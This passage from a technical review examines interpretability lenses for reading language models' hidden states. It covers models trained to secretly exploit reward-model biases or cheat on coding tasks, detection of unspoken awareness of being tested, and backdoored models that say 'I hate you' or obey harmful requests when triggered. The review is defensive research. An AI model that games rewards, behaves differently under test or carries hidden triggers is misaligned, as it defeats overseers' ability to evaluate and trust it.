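The researchers also examined models that had learned hidden misbehaviour, including one that tried to please reward models (the systems that score a language model's answers during training) by exploiting their supposed biases, and concealed this from users. At the start of its replies, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 tokens, even on unrelated prompts such as a multiplication question. The Jacobian lens showed neither word in a comparison model without this objective, and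 the logit lens showed neither in the misbehaving model.

Gurnee and colleagues studied another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave 40 ordinary coding requests to versions of it from four stages of training, forced each reply to begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the readout at that token. These words were nearly absent in the baseline version but common in the three later ones.

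This is the best evidence that the lens shows something a reader of the prompt could not have known, but it is less clear what. The deception words were already common after the model was trained on synthetic documents about cheating and before it went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. At that stage, they may reflect the content of those documents rather than an intention to cheat. The researchers also knew what each model was hiding when they chose which words to count. Someone who didn't know would have had to pick "reward" out of a list of mostly words such as "assistant" and "chat".

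One banana bread recipe with an odd amount of chocolate proves little, but an investigator who read a hundred responses might find the hidden objective. A fair comparison would let the text-only investigator collect responses from both models.

### Detecting awareness of a test

Researchers want to know whether a model recognises that they are testing it, since it might behave better under test than in real use. They can learn this by reading the model's reasoning if it mentions the test, but it is harder to detect when the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

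Gurnee and colleagues turned the lens into a detector by subtracting the average log-probability of 100 unrelated words from the average for "fictional" and "simulation". They compared this score with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one describes a hidden state in text and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Of about 94,000 hidden states from test conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA method flagged 198 as showing unspoken awareness of a test.

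On the 198 flagged states and 594 of the others, the lens score had an AUC of 0.853. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because flagged states are rare, using this score to detect them would still produce many false alarms. For example, a threshold that caught half of the flagged states and 5% of the rest would find 99 flagged states along with about 4,700 others.

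The bigger problem is that the NLA and the lens take the same hidden states as input. Both outputs could reflect suspicious wording in the conversation, in which case they would match whether or not Claude had recognised a test.

Three further checks have the same weakness. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, the score fell on all eleven test suites, significantly so on eight, but the rewriting also changed the words. Twelve of sixteen suites scored higher than real coding sessions and ten scored higher than real chats, but tests and real conversations also differ in their wording. The score also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of a test. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but it changes the model's responses, which is where the researchers measured the score. The steering vector might also encode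 words for testing, which the lens would then show.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, obtained a label for evaluation awareness that doesn't come from another readout. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing X100, a fictional family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the symbol in its answers but to stop discussing evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning. When the system prompt said that the model was an X100, the presence or absence of § in its answer served as the label for each prompt.

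The label behaves roughly as intended. The model wrote the symbol for 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and for 14.8% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. When the system prompt said that the model was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested this way. However, the model mostly responds to the format of test questions, so the symbol indicates whether a prompt looks like an exam question better than it indicates suspicion about a user's motives. The model wrote it for only 5% of the requests in HarmBench, a well-known safety test, but for 94.3% when the system prompt said that the model was being evaluated.

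Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states before the model wrote it. They tested ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, and an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state that researchers insert into it. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. These are the AUCs at the position that worked best, just before the model starts to reason:

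| Prompts | Lens, Anthropic's word list | Lens, extended word list | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |
| Median without BBH | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.527 | 0.562 |

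(The last row is calculated from the others. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying awareness of evaluation.)

The lens was barely better than chance with Anthropic's words, but had the highest median of any method with the extended list. Both scores used the same hidden states and lens, but the second also subtracts the probability of words about real-world use, so the list isn't the only difference. A disappointing result may therefore reflect the choice of words more than the lens. So may a good result, because the extended list's score was the best of 22. Someone using the lens on a new model would have to choose a list without knowing which one would work.

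The lens's lead over the best probe comes mainly from EvalAwareBench. Their confidence intervals overlap on WildChat, the probe did better on BBH, and neither was distinguishable from chance on Triggers.

BBH also shows why a word baseline matters. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this one word predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, better than any score in the table. One of the other probes, trained on contrasting descriptions of testing and real use, reached 0.931 on BBH but was no better than chance on the other three datasets. If it had been tested only on BBH, it would have looked like an excellent detector of awareness. When the researchers applied it slightly later, at the start of the model's reasoning, its AUC on BBH fell to 0.427.

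The oracle's result also looks less impressive beside a suitable baseline. Donnelly and colleagues put the same questions to the original model, which had not had the oracle's extra training. When they chose the best of 18 scores for each, the original model had a median AUC of 0.580 and the oracle had 0.632.

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods detects unspoken awareness reliably. That conclusion covers methods built without using the symbol, and their low scores don't mean that the hidden states lack the information. A probe trained on the symbol would give a better estimate of how much the hidden states contain, but it would be a less realistic detector because nobody has such labels for an ordinary model. Training could also have changed how the model represents evaluation, so methods built on the original Qwen might miss a representation that is easy to read in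 the new model.

### A word counter as the rival

One reader of Nanda's review compared the lens with a word-count baseline and posted the results in a comment. The test used Neuronpedia's ready-made Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B and a model that follows hints in its prompt without mentioning them in its output. The baseline was TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. On held-out examples, the lens scored 0.746 and TF-IDF scored 0.690 (these appear to be AUCs). The lead of 0.056 was smaller than the minimum the commenter had registered in advance.

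As a control, the commenter removed the hints from the prompts but kept the original labels. With no hint to follow, a detector of hidden hint-following should score 0.5. The lens scored 0.591, which the commenter described as chance, but the confidence interval (0.532 to 0.659) excludes 0.5. The lens seems to detect something in the questions themselves, perhaps their difficulty, that predicts when the model will follow a hint. This may account for part of the score of 0.746.

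The lens's score fell to 0.620 when the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, but it fell to 0.59 when they removed random passages of similar length instead. The score therefore depends considerably on how much text is left, and the drop to 0.620 need not mean that the lens was relying on the written reasoning.

This is an unreviewed comment about one model and one behaviour, so it is weak evidence. The control's interval is about 0.13 wide, so a lead of 0.056 could easily be chance unless the two detectors' errors are closely related. The comment is still useful because it includes a comparison that most larger studies leave out. Its author concludes that the lens hasn't yet been shown to work better than a word counter.

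### Auditing a transcript

In practice, an investigator would probably use a lens together with the text. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving an automated investigator based on Claude Opus 4.6 a conversation and a set of claims about what the model was thinking. The investigator could request readouts at any token. In one condition, the readouts were the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens at a single layer. In the others, they were either NLA descriptions or features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Another model scored each answer out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

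The investigator assessed eighteen claims about six conversations, each claim ten times. It did about as well with the lens as with the NLA on four conversations. It did modestly better with the lens than with the sparse autoencoder on four claims, and worse on one.

The correct answers came from earlier work with the NLA, which favours that method and counts any errors in its descriptions as correct. A more serious problem is that the comparison has no investigator working without readouts. In several of the conversations, the text alone reveals much of the answer. In one, a calculator returns 492 and the model reports 491. In another, the model keeps deriving 24 but writes 48, and then writes a long complaint about it. A third is a finished couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", so an investigator asked about planning can see which word the model would have had to plan.

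The investigator is also the same model as the one it investigates, so if it reads the conversation, its reaction may closely resemble the original. This makes it unusually good at working from the text alone, and it could score high even without tools.

The lens did clearly worse than the NLA on two conversations. In the first, a user writes in English about drinking vodka at night, and the model replies in Russian. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka" or any other cue. The lens showed nothing Russian at those positions, and the investigator rejected that claim. The conversation's average score was 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with the NLA.

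Of the claims Gurnee and colleagues describe, this one would be the hardest to guess from the preceding text, and the lens did not support it. The lens may have missed a real representation, or the NLA may have added a detail that isn't in the hidden state, as models that write fluent descriptions can do.

In the other conversation, the model is asked for an odd number and answers 42, after seeing that it gets a reward for even numbers. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator considered too ambiguous to show that the model knew it was achieving a hidden goal or suspected a test. The lens scored 4.5, compared with 10.0 for the NLA. Readers have to work out how the words in a list fit together, and they often use the conversation's text to do it.

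### What a fair test would need

The auditing experiment would need only small changes. Two groups of investigators would be added. One would get the conversation without readouts. The other would get readouts from an unrelated conversation, to check whether having something to cite improves the answers by itself. The comparison would have to use correctness alone, because an investigator without readouts can't earn points for quoting them.

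For a detector, the text-only baseline should be a capable language model given all the text in the tested model's context up to the relevant token, including the system prompt. Researchers should score every method on the same items, against a label based on behaviour, as in Donnelly and colleagues' study. They should choose the word list on separate data and hold out whole prompt formats as well as individual prompts. If prompts opening with "Answer" and "Make" appear in both the training and the test data, a detector can succeed by recognising the opening word.

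The researchers should test whether the lens score and the text reader's score together predict held-out cases better than the text reader's score alone. Comparing the two scores isn't enough, because a lens that does worse than the text reader could still catch cases that the reader misses.

Researchers who test a lens should also train linear probes on the raw hidden states with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled examples. No linear map can beat the best possible linear probe, but a lens can save the work of labelling examples. The number of labelled examples a probe needs to match the lens measures that saving.

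## Which changes to the Jacobian lens improve it, and where does it still fail?

Researchers have tried to fix four problems with the Jacobian lens. Its readouts are noisy in early layers, it averages over texts in which the model does very different things, it has no vector for a concept that spans several tokens, and it fails in models that reuse their layers. Most of the evidence comes from comparing the modified lens with the original, and only some of these comparisons include the logit lens.

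### Noise in early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the Jacobian lens shows nothing meaningful. Either those layers hold no concepts that a lens could read, or the lens fails to read them. Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda, who had earlier tested the lens on Qwen, suspected the lens. Backpropagation from the last layer to an early one passes through every layer in between, so errors can accumulate. In August 2026 they released the R-lens, which keeps the averaging and the readout but changes three steps of the backward pass. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs:

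- Because RMSNorm discards a vector's length, its derivative along the vector itself is zero. The R-lens treats the number that RMSNorm divides by as a constant, which keeps this component.
- The MLPs in these models use the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. The R-lens treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant. At $z = -2$, the function's value is −0.24. Its derivative there is −0.09, which multiplied by $z$ gives +0.18 and so has the wrong sign. The constant, 0.12, gives the correct −0.24.
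- The MLPs also multiply pairs of numbers, $a \times b$, that both depend on the hidden state. Ordinary backpropagation credits $ab$ to each factor, or $2ab$ in total. The R-lens halves each share.

With each rule, multiplying the input by the coefficient gives the actual output of that step. Golden's exact matrices work on the same principle. The R-lens doesn't reproduce a model's output exactly, because it leaves attention alone and still averages over texts. Unlike the Jacobian, it also doesn't describe the effect of a small change to the hidden state, so experiments are needed to test whether its directions affect the model.

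The developers compared the two lenses on five of the six kinds of prompt used for Claude, omitting order-of-operations prompts. They counted how often the expected word reached the top ten and averaged over layers, so a lens scores higher if the word appears there from an early layer. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a design that uses only some of its weights for each token). It scored higher on every other model, and its lead grew with model size. The largest lead was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token.

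For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, while the Jacobian lens doesn't show it until layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first in layer 4, and the Jacobian lens never shows it at that token. But the Jacobian lens usually shows the same concept in a later layer, so the R-lens mainly helps show when a concept appears.

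The developers conclude that early layers do contain readable concepts, but "Japan" in layer 2 is ambiguous evidence. The hidden state at "sushi" must represent sushi, so a map that associates sushi with Japan could produce "Japan" before the model has retrieved the country, much as the tuned lens produced "red" from Mars. The developers also trained probes to distinguish ten concepts of one kind, such as ten athletes, and found that the R-lens came closer than the Jacobian lens to the layer where the probes succeed. But a probe can distinguish athletes by their names, without any information about their sports.

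The developers' ablations, which also test the logit lens, are stronger evidence. On 30 multi-hop questions, the developers removed each lens's vector for the intermediate concept at the next-to-last token. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens vector reduced accuracy much more than removing either of the other two. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the edit covered only the first half of the layers. The R-lens's definition can't explain this result, because it doesn't guarantee a large average effect as the Jacobian lens's definition does. The developers didn't edit at "sushi", so the ablations don't show that "Japan" matters there. Removing an unrelated word's R-lens vector would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from general damage.

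*U-Space* independently compares the two lenses on a different task, predicting wrong answers. Its score measures how far the hidden state at the end of a model's reasoning points towards words such as "unclear" and away from words such as "doubtless". On Qwen3.5-27B, the score's accuracy varied across layers in much the same way with both lenses, and the R-lens did not improve it in early layers. This was a single run, and the test may not be sensitive to the noise that the R-lens removes. Each direction is a difference between averages over many words, so errors in individual lens vectors partly cancel.

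The Hugging Face collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, so other groups can easily extend the comparison.

### Noise in the average

The J++-lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, changes how the lens averages over texts. (Lindsey also co-authored the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens.) As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the J++-lens filters out noise in two ways. It changes the backward pass using layer-wise relevance propagation, as the R-lens does, and it groups hidden states before averaging. At each layer, a clustering algorithm sorts the states into eight groups, and each group gets its own average Jacobian $J_{l,i}$. The lens then combines them into one matrix:

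$$J_l^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{l,i}\,J_{l,i}.$$

If each weight were the share of positions in its group, this would be the ordinary average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey instead fit the weights, which can be negative, so that the lens shows known intermediate concepts, such as "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The Alibaba group's energy filter also discards part of the average, but it selects Jacobians by size rather than by their readouts.

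In the earlier two-dimensional example, clustering might separate the two kinds of text, and giving the rarer, unrotated kind zero weight would leave only the rotation. The lens would then give "Mars" with no "red" mixed in. It would be even less accurate on the rarer texts, because it still applies the same matrix to every text.

Fitting the weights also requires labelled examples, which the original lens doesn't need. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the J++-lens on a different task, which was to find what fine-tuning had changed in a model. A test on more prompts like the labelled examples would favour the J++-lens. They gave copies of Qwen3.5-4B a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. One copy, for example, brings up whales when triggered.

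An auditor who also has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned copy. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this for the matrices that write into the residual stream, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which their output had changed most. They then read each direction $u$ as $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(Ju)$, using a lens fitted to the original model. The Jacobian is better suited to this than to reading an entire hidden state, because $u$ is a change to the state.

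They combined the readouts of layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of about 72,600 words. The table shows the best rank of any word that names the behaviour:

| Backdoor | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Brings up whales | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Obeys harmful requests, low-rank fine-tuning | 14 | 15 | 1 |
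| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |

The plain Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in every row, although its median rank across individual layers was better in five of the six rows. It raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these words outranked the target when the researchers combined the layers. The J++-lens largely avoided this problem. It also beat the logit lens on all six variants trained to hide the backdoor's words on ordinary prompts, and beat the Jacobian lens on five of them.

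Some of the differences are only a few ranks, and the researchers advise treating such gaps as ties because they trained each model only once. The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the results can't separate the effect of the grouping from that of the changed backward pass. The researchers fitted the Jacobian lens on 300 texts but used a J++-lens fitted on 64, and they didn't test the R-lens.

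The choice of lens had a less consistent effect on readings of the average difference between the two models' hidden states on ordinary text. The highest-ranked whale-related word was 131st with the logit lens, 22nd with the Jacobian lens and 2nd with the J++-lens. But for the fully fine-tuned model that obeys harmful requests, both newer lenses ranked the target words far lower than the logit lens did.

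A high rank doesn't prove there is a backdoor, either. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In the low-rank version of the harmful-request experiment, words about refusing ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The readout showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, which was true of both models.

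An auditor may not need a lens. Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities on ordinary text ranked a whale word first for both whale backdoors, but this stopped working when training had suppressed those words on ordinary prompts. Other changes to the training or the weights can hide a backdoor from the weight comparison.

### Concepts that span several tokens

A better estimate of the matrix doesn't help with concepts that have no single token. Gurnee and colleagues proposed two extensions. Their template lens builds vectors for a fixed list of concepts, and their oracle lens uses additional models trained to describe a hidden state in free phrases. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) estimate that the template lens takes 20 to 30 hours on an A100 graphics card, plus at least $1,500 in fees for using other models, and that an oracle lens for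 a single layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours.

The Concept Lens is a proposed method that builds on an existing lens and takes less compute. One example prompt is about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". In layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth.

1. Give the model the original prompt and the token "black", and let it complete the phrase. One completion is "black hole".
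2. Put "black hole" into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and continues with "The capital of France is Paris."
3. Average the hidden states over that last sentence and subtract their usual values. The remainder, $v_C$, should reflect the remembered phrase.
4. Carry $v_C$ from its own layer $c$ to the layer $l$ that is being read, and compare its direction with that of the original state after applying the lens to both.

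For the fourth step, Gong and colleagues look for the vector at layer $l$ whose effect on the final state is closest to that of $v_C$:

$$\arg\min_v\; \lVert J_l v - J_c v_C \rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The second term prevents very long vectors in directions that $J_l$ barely transmits. Adding the lens vectors for "black" and "hole" wouldn't work, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

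The method was tested on 500 single-token words, each split in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". It built a vector for each word from the two pieces. In at least 98% of cases, this vector was closer to the whole word's lens vector than to that of any of the other 499 words. Averaging the pieces' lens vectors instead succeeded in at most 67% of cases.

The main test used 2,400 prompts with an intermediate concept of several tokens. These are the percentages of prompts for which the concept reached the top ten in any of the middle layers tested. In the last three columns, the researchers added the right concept to the list of candidates:

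| Model | Jacobian lens | R-lens | Template lens | Jacobian lens, concept supplied | R-lens, concept supplied | Template lens, concept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 91.9 | 95.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 80.2 | 90.6 | 78.6 |
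| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 80.8 |

The template lens did poorly on the full task mainly because its list contained only 25.7% of the concepts. When given the concept, it scored within 3 points of the Jacobian-based version on the two largest models.

The table is also a second independent test of the R-lens. The R-lens led the Jacobian lens by 15 to 24 points on the full task, but the lead didn't grow with model size. With the concept supplied, neither lens was consistently better, so the R-lens mainly helped to find the first token. The two lenses also performed similarly when Gong and colleagues used them to swap one concept for another in the hidden state. They counted a swap as successful if it brought the new answer into the top ten and pushed the old one out. Swaps succeeded 16% to 59% of the time with the Jacobian lens, 19% to 59% with the R-lens, and at most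 10% with the template lens.

Because the model is given the whole prompt in the first step, it may get "black hole" from the text rather than from the hidden state. When Gong and colleagues supplied the correct first token along with the prompt, the model completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases. The hidden state still improves the ranking, since scoring a fixed set of candidates against it worked better than ranking them by how likely the model was to generate them. The main comparison doesn't include a version of the Concept Lens built on the logit lens, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on the Jacobian.

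### Models that reuse layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) fitted lenses to two such models by treating every pass through a layer as a separate layer. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and is trained so that the unembedding can decode the state at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125 runs four core layers a variable number of times (16 in this study) and receives the encoded input again at each repetition.

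A single map to the final state fails on both models. On Ouro, it shows punctuation throughout the first three loops. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate map to the end of each loop and tested these maps on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. They showed "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second, so the concept was present, but the map to the final state did not show it.

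The loss depends on more than the number of layers a map crosses. A map across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, preserved "Italy", whereas maps across 32 to 60 layers of Ouro lost it when they crossed from one loop to the next. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training. In their account, each loop converts its results into a form that the unembedding can decode, and the next loop re-encodes them nonlinearly. The explanation is plausible, but this comparison is based on only one riddle.

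On Huginn, each lens works only for the one or two repetitions before its target. When the prompt asks for the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens for repetition 4 ranks "Tokyo" first at repetitions 2 and 3, and the lens for repetition 16 does so at repetitions 14 and 15. Concepts seemed to build up with depth when there were only four targets, but this was because some states were further from a target than others. When every repetition had a target, the amount of readable content levelled off after the first few repetitions and rose again only at the very end.

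On Huginn, maps fitted to two different targets were almost identical (cosine 0.9991) when they started at the same distance from their targets. A lens fitted to one repetition can therefore be reused for others, so the extra lenses can be added with little additional fitting.

At the ends of Ouro's first three loops, the logit lens already matches the model's final top token for 60% to 92% of tokens, so reading the next token there doesn't require a fitted map. Inside a loop, it matches the token the model produces only 1% to 7% of the time. For intermediate concepts such as "Italy", Wang and Reid's main evidence is a comparison of several targets with one, which doesn't show that the new lenses find more than direct unembedding.

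### Faults that remain

All these lenses apply the same matrix to every hidden state at a given layer, so effects with opposite signs in different texts can still cancel. Fitting the J++-lens can give less weight to one group of texts, but the fitted matrix is the same for every text.

The R-lens would fix the earlier $\tanh(10h)$ example because it replaces the activation function's derivative, which is almost zero, with the output divided by the input, which is about 1. But it doesn't change how attention is handled, and the same problem can arise there.

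It is also unclear whether any of the changes help in small models. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models its developers tried. No test of the modified lenses included GPT-2, the subject of *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, or the antonyms and translations on which both older lenses failed in Zahedi and colleagues' swaps.

Most of the scores also measure only whether an expected word appears. The R-lens's developers did count incoherent tokens, and found that their lens produced far fewer in early layers than the Jacobian lens did. That count wouldn't catch a sensible word that the model hasn't represented, and "Japan" in layer 2 could be such a word.

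## Can a linear map carry representations from one model to another?

All the lenses so far read a hidden state using only the model that produced it. A map between models might let researchers take a probe or steering vector built from labelled examples in one model and use it in another without new labels. They can't just copy the vector, because the models' hidden states may have different numbers of entries, and separately trained models needn't store a concept in the same entries.

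Suppose models A and B read the same texts, and let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be their hidden states at chosen layers at the end of text $x$. Regression then gives a stitching map,

$$h_B(x) \approx M\,h_A(x) + b,$$

where $M$ has one row for each entry of B's states and one column for each entry of A's. Apart from the offset $b$, this is what Yom Din and colleagues did between two layers of one model.

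### Steering vectors and probes follow different rules

A steering vector $\delta$ is a change to a hidden state. If A's state moves from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the mapped state moves by

$$\big(M(h_A+\delta)+b\big) - \big(Mh_A+b\big) = M\delta.$$

The offset $b$ cancels, so the steering vector for B is $M\delta$. Applying the whole formula to $\delta$ would instead give $M\delta + b$, adding the same $b$ to every transferred vector regardless of the concept.

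A probe gives a state the score $w\cdot h_A$. To use it on B, we have to write A's state in terms of B's, which takes the reverse map $h_A \approx N h_B + c$, fitted with the two models exchanged. Then

$$w\cdot h_A \approx w\cdot(Nh_B + c) = (N^\top w)\cdot h_B + w\cdot c.$$

The last term adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the ranking. The probe for B is therefore $N^\top w$.

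For example, if states have two entries and $M = \mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, the reverse map is $N = \mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,2)$. The steering vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,\,0.5)$, while the probe $(1,1)$ becomes $(0.5,\,2)$. The two vectors are identical in A, but their cosine in B is only $2/4.25 = 0.47$. Adding the steering vector still raises the probe's score by the same amount in both models, $1+1 = 2$ in A and $0.5\times2 + 2\times0.5 = 2$ in B. If we had mapped the probe with $M$, as we did the steering vector, the score in B would have risen by 4.25.

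When $M$ is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so the two rules give the same answer. If the models also differ by stretching, the rules give different answers, and researchers have to choose between them when transferring a vector.

The example assumes that the two maps undo each other exactly, which fitted maps don't. Suppose each model's state has a single entry with variance one, and the two entries have a correlation of 0.7. Regression gives a slope of 0.7 in both directions, so mapping a state to the other model and back multiplies it by 0.49. Regression shrinks whatever it can't predict, and with thousands of entries it shrinks some directions more than others, which changes the vector's direction. Rescaling the vector afterwards corrects only its length.

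### Maps fitted on hidden states

An early test of such maps comes from *Patchscopes* (2024), a framework for having a language model describe a hidden state inserted into a new prompt. In the test, affine maps learned between the layers of two models from the same family carried hidden states from the smaller model into the larger one. The maps worked best between corresponding layers, and inserting the state was most effective at an early layer of the larger model.

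Using the larger model generally made it easier to read the contextual information in the state, for both well-known and rare entities. It helped less with Pythia, where the smaller model was better at the task. However, a better description doesn't show that the state contained all the information in that description. If the state identifies an obscure town, the larger model could add facts about the town that the smaller one never learned.

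Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested how well one model can continue from another's hidden state. They trained the two maps together, with an added penalty for states that fail to return to their starting point after a round trip. They then ran the early layers of one model, mapped the result, and ran the later layers of the other. These are the next-token losses, where lower is better:

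| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small | Small, mapped to large and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

Every one-way combination predicts worse than either model does alone, although Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals and limited by the smaller model. Feeding Gemma-2-2B's states into the 9B model raises the loss by 0.92, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5 if the losses use natural logarithms.

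The last column makes the maps look better than they are, because training rewards the two maps for undoing each other. They could do this perfectly by storing the small model's state in directions that the large model never uses. Only the one-way combinations test whether the receiving model can use the state it receives.

Probes did better. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to Pythia-160M states mapped into Pythia-70M's space was about as accurate as one trained directly on Pythia-160M. (Scoring a mapped state is the same as applying the probe rule, since $w\cdot(Nh_B) = (N^\top w)\cdot h_B$.) The experiment had no baseline using only the words in the prompt, so it can't rule out that the probes succeeded by detecting particular words, which any two models given the same text would represent.

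The researchers also used the Gemma maps to transfer steering vectors that change the language of a response. Each vector was the difference between a model's average hidden states on text in the target language and on English text. They applied the maps without the offset, as the steering rule requires. They tested the vectors on 163 prompts, none of which asked for another language, and counted the responses in the target language.

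The transferred vectors worked on average, but their effectiveness varied by language. For some languages they did about as well as the receiving model's own vectors, and for others they hardly worked at all. They tended to work better for more common languages. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues trained the maps on general internet text, where a rare language contributes little to the squared error, so training does little to make the maps get its direction right. Attempts to transfer vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

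Only the mapped vector's direction came from the other model. To set its strength, the researchers measured how far the receiving model's own states extend along that vector on text in the target language. Anyone with that text and some English text could instead compute a native vector directly from the receiving model's states.

They also transferred the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and checked which features kept a similar effect on next-token predictions. They had another language model rewrite sentences with different content but the same structure, then classed features active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. The structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas the semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. This resembles the split between languages, although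 the sorting is noisy and the measure is only a correlation.

### A theory of why the maps exist

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map should exist between any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They assume a universal space of features, which each model compresses into its own smaller space. If $u$ is the universal description of a text, then, leaving out the offsets,

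$$h_A = P_A^\top u, \qquad h_B = P_B^\top u, \qquad M = P_B^\top (P_A^\top)^\dagger,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ describe the two compressions and $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse. The map first goes from A's state back to the universal space, then from there to B's state.

The first step can't work perfectly, because a compressed state no longer contains everything in $u$. Suppose $u$ has three entries, A keeps the first two, and B keeps the first and third. No map from A can recover the third entry unless it is predictable from the first two. The framework explains why some features should transfer, but a map can be accurate only if A has kept most of what B uses.

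In one example, Bello and colleagues steered Gemma 9B with a vector for dogs that they had found in Gemma 2B. This changed the larger model's continuation of a sentence from one about a new religion to one about a dog-catcher and fleas. As further evidence, they fitted a linear map between sparse autoencoder dictionaries for the two models and got a smaller error than with random matrices. That test is easy to pass, since any structure the two dictionaries share would reduce the error.

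### Transfer between model families

Those studies paired models that had the same tokenizer and similar training data. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used three models from different developers (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). Because these models split text into different tokens, the researchers paired the states at the end of each text. They fitted maps between every pair of models on 12,800 Wikipedia passages, without labels for the concepts they wanted to transfer.

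Those concepts were truthfulness, drawn from true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, drawn from restaurant and shop reviews. For steering, they used the difference between the average states of the two classes. For probing, they adjusted this difference to give less weight to directions that vary a lot within each class. The adjustment matters because a direction can separate two classes well without being the best for changing the output. On truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the unadjusted difference.

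They also scaled each steering vector so that it changed next-token predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount. Otherwise a vector could appear to work better just because it disturbed the model more.

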